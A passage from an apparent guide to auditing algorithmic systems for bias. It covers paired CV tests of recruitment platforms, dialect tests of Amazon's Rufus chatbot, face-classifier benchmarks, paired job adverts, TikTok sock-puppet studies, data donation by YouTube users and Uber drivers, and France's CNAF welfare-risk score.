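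| Benchmark set | A collection of cases with known correct answers | Error rates between groups | Wrong labels, or lower-quality cases for one group |
| Paired adverts | Two similar adverts that run at the same time | Who sees each advert | The adverts differ in some other way that affects who responds |
| Sock puppets | Accounts with different viewing histories | What the platform recommends to each account | The platform blocks accounts, or their histories differ in unintended ways |

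### Paired inputs

Unlike a housing tester, who could not visit the same agent twice as a stranger, a software auditor can often submit the same case many times. Auditors should do this before changing any of its details, because many AI systems give different answers to identical inputs.

*Humanless Resources*, a report by the London campaign group Privacy International, describes a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Both use AI to score applicants against a job description. The group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each wrote a CV for one of the roles and sent it to all ten listings for that role.

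Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's CV scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, with eight of the ten technologist applications scoring 28%. When Privacy International told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, this variation put two of the ten legal officer applications below the threshold. Talenteria also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

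Suppose an auditor had submitted one CV with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name, and the scores had differed by 1.7 points. Talenteria produced a gap that large between identical CVs. The range of the legal officer scores suggests a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of roughly 0.56. If the auditor submits each version *n* times, the typical chance error in the difference between the two averages is

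0.56 × √(2/*n*)

That is about 0.8 points for single submissions, 0.25 for ten of each and 0.08 for a hundred. With ten of each, the auditor could not distinguish a gap smaller than about half a point from chance.

The full procedure for a paired test is as follows:

1. Submit one unchanged input at least ten times and record how much the result varies.
2. Write several different base inputs. An auditor who repeats a single CV learns how random the system is, but not how it treats other CVs.
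3. Make a second version of each input that differs only in the attribute under study. Ask someone who doesn't know the attribute to look for other differences.
4. Submit the versions in random order over a short period, using new accounts or clearing the history each time.
5. Record what happens to the applicant as well as the score.
6. Compare the gap within pairs with the variation between identical inputs.

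Submitting inputs in random order guards against updates during a test. Talenteria (2026) told the group that it releases a new version about once a month and has replaced the models used in the test. Human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently, as Talenteria pointed out, but a recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 cannot know that the next attempt might produce 7.

Privacy International also compared the human-written CVs with versions by ChatGPT. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT versions higher, even though one listed a placeholder instead of a degree. This comparison is weaker than the test of identical CVs. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff pasted the whole job listing into ChatGPT, so its CVs repeated the wording of the advert, which Talenteria says can raise a score. A third CV, written by a person using the same keywords, would have separated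 the effect of the wording from that of the author. The group also submitted the human-written CVs first, so a platform update between the rounds could have contributed to the difference. The largest gap it reported, 3.67 points on Talenteria, exaggerates the difference because it compares the best ChatGPT score with the worst human one.

### A chatbot and five dialects

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, works equally well for people who write in different dialects of English. They took their questions from examples that Amazon had published, so the company would have little basis for calling them unrealistic. They then rewrote the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English with Multi-VALUE, a program that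 applies grammatical rules documented by linguists.

The researchers also made every version less formal in stages, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. They typed the prompts into the app by hand from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one. Rufus consistently gave the same response to the same prompt, so they did not repeat the full set.

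Amazon's chatbot Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in "standard" American English. The researchers traced many of the errors to one grammatical feature, which gives Amazon's engineers a specific problem to fix. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong. When otherwise identical questions left it out, Rufus failed on 25 of 36, or 69%, by searching for other products instead of answering.

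Harvey and colleagues wrote new prompts because they had found a flaw in a set of paired tweets that earlier auditors used. Crowdworkers had translated the tweets from African American English into standard English, but had also made them more formal and removed some of the swearing. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A language model that judged the original's writer more harshly might have been responding to the swearing instead of the dialect.

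Computer-generated dialect can be unreliable. Multi-VALUE, the software that converted the prompts into dialect, left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged and altered some Appalachian ones so heavily that the researchers had to generate them again. The results show how Rufus handles text with certain dialect features, but Black or Singaporean customers may not write to a shopping assistant that way.

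Because typing prompts by hand is slow, the researchers also tried a substitute for Rufus. They gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, what was said to be Rufus's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, though agreement would be high anyway if both rarely did so. The researchers could not test the copy's accuracy because it had no access to Amazon's product pages. A copy is useful for trying out a large test, but the auditor should confirm any important finding on the real system.

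The wording of a test can also reveal the attribute under study. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play invented characters of different races, genders and political views, and compared the characters' choices in everyday situations. They rejected a scenario that contrasted "exploring international foods" with "browsing local products" because it could link race with foreignness. When a scenario produced a significant difference, two researchers who had not been told the attribute tried to guess it from the text. If both guessed correctly, the team reviewed the scenario together. The team excluded 26 of the 40 scenarios it reviewed.

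Alexander and colleagues ended up with 506 cases of bias but disclose that this number does not measure how common bias is. They tested 804 combinations of activity and attribute, and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant difference. They kept differences that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Even for a model with no bias, one attempt at each combination could produce about 40 such cases, and rewrites would add more. An auditor who wants to know how often bias occurs should fix the list of scenarios in advance and also report those that show no difference.

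### Benchmark sets

An auditor can change only the name on a CV, but cannot easily change only one trait in a photograph of a real face. The auditor can instead collect real cases, label each with the correct answer and compare the system's error rates between groups. The abortion-law audit of chatbots worked this way, with the correct answers taken from state law.

The best-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The image sets researchers used at the time showed mostly people with lighter skin, about 80% in one set and 86% in another, so a product could do well overall and still fail often on darker faces.

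Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because many of the members were women. Annotators recorded gender from names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point medical scale that the researchers then divided into lighter and darker halves. The products made these errors:

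| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates were only 6% to 12%, but the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, so separate comparisons by gender and by skin type would also have understated the problem. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments could explain the pattern, the researchers repeated the comparison with the South African members alone, a group that included people with lighter and darker skin, and the pattern remained.

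These figures describe products from 2017. A later re-test found large improvements, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender classification from its face-analysis service. The test design is still useful, but it used formal portraits, which are easier to classify than security footage, and its labels allowed only two genders. An auditor who repeats the test should use new images, because the company may have trained its product on the published ones.

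### Paired adverts

Advertisers choose an audience and a goal, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the advert. Before 2021, researchers had shown that Facebook delivered adverts for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver unevenly by gender and race, even when the target audience was balanced. Facebook could still argue that its algorithm was finding suitable people, because US employment law allows preferences based on qualifications that a job truly requires.

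Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why job adverts reach different proportions of men and women. They advertised pairs of real jobs with similar requirements but different gender balances in their existing workforces. One pair was driver jobs at the pizza chain Domino's, where most drivers are men, and the grocery service Instacart, where most are women. The two adverts should reach about the same proportion of women if the algorithm chose who saw the adverts by qualifications alone, but the Instacart advert should reach more women if the algorithm reproduced the existing workforces.

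The study lists four possible sources of skew in who sees an advert: the advertiser's targeting, the platform's delivery algorithm, the advertiser's goal, and circumstances such as who is online or what rival advertisers bid. Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same gender-balanced audience, so targeting and outside circumstances should have affected them equally. The advertiser's goal also has to match. An advertiser who asks for clicks instead of views may get a skewed audience because one group clicks more, and it is then unclear whether the advertiser or the platform is legally responsible.

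LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender to advertisers, only details such as their location. The researchers therefore used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience in which the men lived in some areas and the women in others, so that location revealed gender. They then swapped the areas to check that location itself was not causing the result.

Imana and colleagues found a statistically significant skew by gender on Facebook that qualifications could not justify. They found none on LinkedIn, although that does not prove there was none. The comparison is also less controlled than one between paired CVs, because Domino's and Instacart differ as brands. If women responded more to Instacart's advert because they already shopped there, Facebook's algorithm could have learned from that. Facebook would still be showing a job to fewer men for a reason unrelated to their ability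 to do it, but outsiders could not tell where the algorithm had learned the association.

The same researchers applied the design to race in 2024, pairing for-profit college adverts with public university adverts. Meta showed the for-profit college adverts to a relatively larger share of Black users. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users. The case drew on advertising tests by the campaign group Global Witness.

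### Sock puppets in the 2024 US election

An auditor can use paired adverts to test which people a platform shows a message to, and accounts that imitate different people to test which messages it shows each of them. Opening such accounts usually breaches the platform's terms. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) used them from April to November 2024 for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, which *Nature* published in 2026.

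The team started 21 new accounts each week. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts imitated Democrats and three imitated Republicans, and Georgia also had three neutral accounts. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account on Springer Nature Communities, explains that each TikTok account ran on a phone with a false GPS location. The team routed the phones' traffic through its own servers in case TikTok recognised commercial ones, and reset every phone at the end of the week.

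On the first day, the researchers trained each partisan account by having it watch up to 400 videos from channels that supported its party. They matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes so that neither side trained on more popular videos. The neutral accounts skipped this stage. For the next six days, every account watched the videos TikTok recommended, in batches of ten with an hour's pause between batches to avoid detection.

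Auditors who train accounts should check that the training worked before they rely on it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on partisan channels, then checked whether about 60 recommendations per account reflected the intended leaning. It collected these without playing the videos, since watching them could have changed later recommendations.

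Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs with constructed TikTok accounts, of which 323 were usable. TikTok detected some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection. Such losses can distort a comparison if they affect one side more. The team therefore paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, counted only as many videos from each account as the shorter run in the pair contained, and dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos.

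The accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos. Three language models classified the political stance of the videos from their transcripts, and the researchers used the majority classification. Only 23% of the distinct videos had English transcripts, though the researchers found a similar partisan balance in a sample of the others.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the opposing side. These figures are best read as percentage points, because Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts, a relative difference much larger than 7.5%.

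The researchers tested whether the Republican skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 models of what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had recommended videos by likes, shares, follower counts and other public measures. None produced a Republican skew as large as the real one, and most produced a Democratic skew. The researchers also checked whether Democrats commented on Republican videos more than Republicans did on Democratic ones, and found no significant difference. But TikTok may use signals that outsiders cannot see, such as watch time, and these could still explain the skew.

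In the training material, more of the Republican channels belonged to independent creators, while more of the Democratic ones belonged to officeholders. Matching channels by followers and likes does not remove that difference, so TikTok may have responded partly to the type of creator.

The neutral accounts had neither a political leaning nor a viewing history, so they differed from the partisan ones in two ways. A better control is an account that watches both sides. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) examined X in the last weeks before the same election, using 120 accounts divided into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups, and collected more than 9 million posts. Auditors can also vary the accounts' interest in politics and news, as Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) did with about 200 accounts in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*.

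### From staged tests to real people

The TikTok researchers measured what automated accounts saw and had no data on how anyone voted. They say they cannot tell whether TikTok designed the skew or it emerged from how the system responds to what people post and watch. Such findings are easy to overstate. IBTimes UK announced in the headline of *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026) that the research confirmed that algorithms "systematically pushed Trump to victory".

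CV tests also reveal a system's output but not the decision that follows. Talenteria says that employers, not its software, make hiring decisions. Privacy International could show that the scores were unreliable, but not how often recruiters follow them. An auditor would have to observe recruiters or obtain their records to find that out.

Platforms have long complained that staged accounts do not behave like people. When *The Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok in 2021, the company objected that real users have more varied interests. The complaint is fair when an auditor uses such accounts to estimate how much political content a typical person sees, because few people watch 400 partisan videos on their first day.

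The objection that test accounts behave artificially is weaker against a comparison between two groups of accounts, because both are equally artificial. To explain the gap between Republican and Democratic accounts on TikTok, the artificial behaviour would have to affect the two groups differently. TikTok holds the records of what real users see, so it could publish better figures if it thinks these are misleading.

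The researchers looked for support in a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content that matched their politics. This agrees only loosely with the experiment. When asked an open question about changes to their feed overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned a shift towards either party. People may also misremember their feeds or notice what they expect to see.

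Each account in the experiment existed for a week. Someone who has used TikTok for years, follows friends and skips most political videos may see a larger skew, a smaller one or none. Finding out would require records from such users.

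## Collecting evidence from users and affected people

Auditors can also ask users for records of their own feeds, fares and scores. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, argues that audits built on such records are more impartial than other outside audits because the auditor does not depend on the platform for information. The auditor has this independence when recording what appears on a user's screen. But if users ask the company for a copy of their data, the company still decides what the files contain.

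### How data donation works

Data donation usually has five steps:

1. The auditor recruits volunteers through the press, adverts or an organisation they already trust. It asks for their age, gender and other details that it will need to compare them with users in general.
2. Each volunteer gives written consent. According to Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, volunteers should know what the auditor will collect, why, where and for how long it will store the data, and who else will receive them.
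3. The auditor collects the records. A browser extension copies what the volunteer sees from the day of installation, but usually misses the phone app. A data export, which users request from the platform, can go back years and include the app, but may leave out items that the platform displayed and the user ignored.
4. The auditor deletes other people's data, such as friends' names and private messages, preferably on the volunteer's own device before anything leaves it. It then removes details that identify the volunteer. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues suggest replacing birth dates with ages and postcodes with the name of the local authority.
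5. In the analysis, the auditor calculates a result for each volunteer before averaging, so that a few heavy users don't dominate.

Extensions also depend on the platform's tolerance, as AlgorithmWatch found when Facebook's objections ended its Instagram project.

### Mozilla's two studies of YouTube

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran two of the largest data donation projects. For the first, which it published in 2021, 37,380 people installed an extension that let them report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Over ten months, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove about 70% of viewing time, so this figure alone doesn't show that people regretted recommended videos more often than others. Mozilla's finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to report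 a recommended video than one they had searched for is more informative. Both findings come from fewer than 5% of those who installed the extension, and each volunteer decided what counted as a regret.

The second study, from 2022, was a randomised experiment with 22,722 volunteers. The extension added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or no signal in the control group. The extension recorded more than 567 million recommendations, and a model trained on human judgements identified those that resembled videos the volunteer had rejected. Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" prevented 11%.

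YouTube replied that its controls are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This objection is somewhat convincing for the channel control, because Mozilla counted similar videos from other channels as failures even though the control is only supposed to remove one channel. It is less convincing for "not interested", which most users would expect to do more than it did.

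### How Uber drivers obtained their pay records

Uber's British drivers used to know how the company divided a fare, because it took a fixed share, most recently 25%. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) audited Uber with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their personal data from Uber. The audit used records from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber's reply for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files. Worker Info Exchange processed the files on a dedicated laptop in its office, then gave the University of Oxford researchers a version without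 names, in which a code replaced each driver's ID.

The trips in the files were not numbered, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They also had to leave out Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing, because the field for the passenger's fare temporarily held something else. Drivers and passengers confirmed when the field held the fare again.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
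|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay including waiting time, for 114 drivers active throughout | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Drivers also had to cover fuel, insurance and maintenance from their pay. Of the 114 who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

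Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company had earlier told the press that its share had "remained stable for many years". That is true on one measure, as the study found that Uber's mean share was still 25%. But Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. If it keeps nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £20 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 40%. Uber also deducts passenger discounts and some fees when it calculates its share, whereas Binns and colleagues did not.

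Pay also became harder to predict from experience. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips and tested it on the next year's, using R², where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern too.

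The study's evidence is strongest on how Uber divides fares, because dynamic pricing directly changed that split. More drivers joining or a change in passenger demand could also have lowered hourly pay, and the study cannot separate these causes from dynamic pricing. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, still calls the study the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country.

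Drivers influenced what the study measured. Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a job, and an auditor who relied on its records might have done the same. At a workshop, 15 drivers said waiting time mattered to them because having too many drivers on the road costs Uber nothing. The UK Supreme Court had also ruled in 2021 that time spent available for work in the app counts as working time. The fall in pay is much larger when waiting time is included.

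### Eticas's community-led audits

Eticas has made cooperation with affected people a general method. According to Eticas' *Latest News*, its 2026 guide to community-led audits describes six cases in four countries over nearly a decade. Affected people and the groups that work with them help choose the system, propose possible harms, design the test and interpret the results. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise agreeing at the start how the community will use the findings, such as in a lawsuit, so that the audit produces evidence suited to that use.

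In one community-led audit, still in progress in January 2025, Eticas examined whether ride-hailing apps in Spain serve Roma neighbourhoods as well as they serve other areas. The apps set prices and match drivers with passengers partly based on past travel in each area, so a neighbourhood with few past trips might get worse service. Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* had already reported higher fares in low-income areas. Many Roma live in informal settlements that official records don't show, and the auditors would not have known where to test without location data from Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a long-established Roma organisation.

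If such a test finds worse service in Roma neighbourhoods, the cause may still be hard to establish. Many of the settlements are on the edges of cities, where cars may be scarce for everyone, so the fairest comparison is with other outlying areas at the same hours. Drivers may also refuse to go to Roma neighbourhoods. In *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, a field experiment with 1,005 ride requests on a Hungarian carpooling platform, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits found that drivers widely discriminated against Roma passengers. An algorithm that learns from such refusals could add to the problem, but waiting times alone cannot separate its effect from that of the drivers.

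Another audit, Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023), tested Azul, a tool that Zurich Insurance's Spanish business used to quote prices for life insurance. Azul estimated customers' age, body mass index and smoking status through a webcam. The audit compared 20 people with Down syndrome, 8 of them women, with 20 people without it. All were between 19 and 32. Cedown Jerez, a local Down syndrome organisation, recruited the participants with Down syndrome, whom outsiders would have struggled to reach.

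Azul's age estimates were wrong by an average of 7.19 years for people with Down syndrome and 4.45 years for the others. Among people with Down syndrome, it tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. It estimated that a 23-year-old woman was 5 and a 24-year-old woman was 8. Without these two errors, which account for 34 of the group's total of about 144 years, the group's average error would be 6.1 years. The audit shows that Azul could make absurd mistakes, but it included only eight women with Down syndrome, too few to establish how Azul treated such women in general.

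Eticas also tested DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis tool. It correctly classified 43% of the women with Down syndrome as women, compared with 80% of those without. However, the comparison photographs showed famous people, and DeepFace's developer had trained its gender classifier mainly on pictures of celebrities, which may explain some of the gap. Photographs of unknown people, taken in similar conditions to the photographs of people with Down syndrome, would have made a better comparison.

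"Community-led" overstates the community's role in the Azul audit. The participants mainly provided data, and the people Eticas interviewed beforehand were specialists in technology, law, policy and activism. The Uber drivers had more influence on their audit.

### What participants notice and what they miss

People can easily report a low fare, but a biased search ranking is harder to notice because users don't see what it leaves out. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine built for the study. It searched Wikipedia with either an older program that matches keywords or a neural network that responds to meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword program put few relevant pages near the top, while the neural network ranked the pages almost perfectly.

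Participants rated the results and also described how a ranking might distort what people know, misrepresent groups or cause harm later. They asked to see which documents the engine searched and how it ranked them. But the neural network's good results had made them less critical, and they missed manipulations that the researchers had secretly made to a ranking. An auditor who relies on users to find problems should therefore plant a few known faults to learn which kinds users overlook.

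Familiar stereotypes can also escape notice. Alexander and colleagues showed pairs of their cases of bias in AI agents to 500 paid American participants, who chose which case in each pair more urgently needed review. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, but another found it realistic. Auditors can use such votes to decide what to investigate first, but should not rely on them to determine what counts as bias.

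Some people don't know that a system affects them. When Eticas studied RisCanvi, which assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, the prisoners were among those least aware of it. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* reports that people without AI expertise offer insights that others overlook, but need substantial support to do so.

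### Volunteers are not a random sample

People who volunteer for an audit often have a particular reason to, so they may not represent everyone the system affects. The 258 Uber drivers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers. Drivers with complaints may be overrepresented in this group, which would make pay or treatment look worse than it is.

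Quotas can help during recruitment. The auditor sets a number of places for each age group, region or other category, and stops accepting people once a category is full. Rezk and colleagues did something similar when they chose 21 of 32 applicants to balance age, background and motivation. But quotas cannot add people whom the recruitment never reaches. Rezk and colleagues had advertised only on a university campus, so most of their participants were still students or researchers.

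Weighting corrects an unbalanced sample after recruitment. Each volunteer's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Drivers under 40 made up 58% of the Uber sample. An earlier study based on Uber's own records found that 52% of its drivers were under 40, which would give each younger driver a weight of 52/58, or 0.90, and each older driver a weight of 48/42, or 1.14. In figures from London's transport regulator, which cover all private-hire drivers, only 32% were under 40. The weights would then be 0.55 and 1.62, and estimates from the 258 drivers would be about as precise as estimates from 200 unweighted drivers. Neither set of weights removes the bias if dissatisfied drivers of every age are more likely to join.

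Comparing the same volunteers over time gives some protection against a sample with too many badly paid drivers, because a driver who was badly paid both before and after the change does not create an apparent fall in pay. In the Uber study, pay fell more for drivers who stayed than the average for all drivers suggested, because newer drivers earned more and raised that average.

Randomly assigning tasks within the panel gives even stronger evidence. Mozilla's 2022 volunteers were probably more interested in controlling their recommendations than most YouTube users, but random assignment spread that interest evenly across the groups. The buttons therefore did differ in their effects for these volunteers, though the effects could be larger or smaller for other people.

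If none of these methods is possible, the auditor can still show that a harm exists. One well-documented case is enough to prove that Azul could mistake an adult for a small child. To say how often this happens, the auditor needs a representative sample of Azul's users.

### Burden and risk for participants

Participants give up time, and some also risk their income. Drivers who help audit Uber depend on it for work, so it matters that the Oxford researchers could not identify individuals from the data they received. Auditors can pay participants for their time. Rezk and colleagues paid £40 for a workshop, and Alexander and colleagues paid about $19 an hour. But payment may also attract people who care more about the money than the subject, which is a drawback if the auditor needs careful reports.

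An audit can also expose people to the practice it criticises. Azul treated a click on a "More Information" button as consent to analyse the person's face. Eticas considered this inadequate, especially for people who have difficulty with complex text, yet its participants had to click the button to take the test. Eticas told them to skip the page that asked for a name and email address. Auditors should also explain to participants in plain language that the company will receive their image, and let them stop at any point.

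Some data endanger a whole group, including people who never agreed to take part. A map of informal Roma settlements could help officials evict the residents or help hostile neighbours find them. Removing names does not prevent this harm, because the locations themselves are sensitive. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend publishing only aggregated or synthetic extracts of such data and requiring other researchers to apply for access to the rest.

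## Working from decision records and model files

Volunteers can show an auditor what a system decided about them, but only the agency that runs the system has records on everyone. Zaccour and colleagues found fewer audits of public agencies' decision systems than of online platforms and language models. Amnesty International warns that investigations of agencies' systems can take years, which is one reason there are fewer of them.

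### From a request to a comparison

An audit based on records usually has six steps:

1. The auditor requests the documents. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, which help the auditor to name the right ones. Source code may not be enough. The code of a simple score contains the weight of each variable, but a machine-learning program often stores what it learned in a separate model file, and nobody can calculate scores without it.
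2. The auditor establishes what each field means. "Income" could be monthly or yearly, and the claimant may have declared it or an employer may have confirmed it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers often treat documentation as optional, so the auditor may need to ask someone who entered the data.
3. The auditor links each decision to what happened next. If an agency accuses a claimant of fraud and loses on appeal, the record should count as a mistake by the agency.
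4. If possible, the auditor runs the model or rebuilds it, and first checks that it reproduces some scores that the agency actually gave.
5. The auditor compares groups.
6. The auditor asks case workers how they use the score, and asks affected people what a check was like. Amnesty advises adapting the interviews for people who have been through traumatic events.

Few auditors obtain enough to complete every step.

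### France: code without claimants

CNAF, France's national family benefits agency, calculates a monthly score between 0 and 1 for each of more than 13 million households. Inspectors use the scores to decide whom to check. The score predicts overpayments, most of which result from mistakes rather than fraud.

CNAF at first released the code with the variables blacked out, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and the campaign Changer de Cap then persuaded France's commission on access to documents that CNAF should release earlier versions. CNAF had argued that fraudsters could use the criteria to assemble convincing files. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* analyses the versions used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. CNAF still hid six variables in the earlier version and three in the later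 one, and refused to release the version then in use.

La Quadrature du Net had the formula but no data on claimants, so it invented five households with two children each. It varied their work, income, benefits, marital status and disability, and made assumptions about the rest of the formula's roughly thirty variables. The well-off family scored far lower than the couple on minimum income benefit or the family with a disabled worker. The formula had no variable for single parenthood, but it still penalised single parents because it counted the months that the heads of a household had worked in the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for one parent.

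According to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the formula adds up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converts the total to a score. With the usual conversion, a change that doubles the odds raises one household's score from 1% to 2% and another's from 40% to 57%. This is why La Quadrature du Net could argue that a separation or a house move hardly affects a rich family's chance of a check but can trigger one for a poor family.

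Scoring invented households shows how a score responds to a change in circumstances, but not how many real households are in each situation or how many of them CNAF checks. La Quadrature du Net presented its scores as indicative only. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes a similar test, done with the newspaper *Le Monde*, that also used code from CNAF.

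CNAF replaced the model in January 2026 and published the new code, so auditors no longer have to guess at hidden variables. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists the odds ratio for each variable, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a large and lasting overpayment (at least €600 over at least six months). The table compares two couples, using the formula for months before the state began to prefill income forms:

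| Variable | Couple A | Odds ratio | Couple B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | One partner has no job | 1.3 | Both work | 0.8 |
| Income | 60–100% of the minimum wage | 1.1 | At least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 |
| Benefits per month | €200–1,400 | 1.5 | Under €200 | 1 |
| In-work bonus per month | Over €250 | 2.7 | None | 1 |
| Product | | 5.8 | | 0.4 |

On these four variables alone, couple A's odds are about 14 times couple B's. If couple B's risk were 4%, couple A's would be about 38%.

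CNAF left sex, nationality, address, past checks and how often claimants contact the agency out of the score. It kept income and benefits, arguing that these explain where mistakes happen. In a random sample of files, 42% of households with the largest in-work bonus had a large and lasting overpayment, compared with 11% of those with no bonus. La Quadrature du Net had predicted in 2023 that any version of the score would single out poor people, because means-tested benefits have complicated rules that produce errors. Both sides therefore agree that the score selects low-income households more often than wealthier ones, but they disagree about whether that is lawful.

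Fifteen organisations took the dispute to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more joined them in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). By then, the French ombudsman had told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory. In *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, argues that an agency may use a protected characteristic to calculate a benefit but not to choose whom to inspect.

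The lawyer's main evidence of unequal effects is CNAF's own study of the 5% of households with the highest scores, in which recipients of several benefits for poorer families were overrepresented. CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable. The lawyer replies, correctly, that it covered every claimant in 2024, so an unlucky sample cannot explain the result. But the study describes the households that scored highest, not those that inspectors checked. Checks prompted by the score reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021.

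EU privacy law restricts fully automated decisions, so it also matters legally how far the score decides who is checked. The lawyer quotes minutes of CNAF's ethics committee from November 2025, according to which inspectors check almost all of the top 1% of files. The committee also heard that 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went a year without a check, which CNAF took as a sign that decisions are not automatic. That inference is weak because CNAF's rules also required at least 12 or 18 months between two such checks, so some of the 37% may have gone unchecked only because an inspector had visited recently.

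In 2024, checks based on the score made up 46% of CNAF's in-person checks but under 1% of all its checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons. The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, an April 2026 report by the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, describes the use of algorithms in French benefit checks as uneven but strongly encouraged.

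### Sweden: counts without a model

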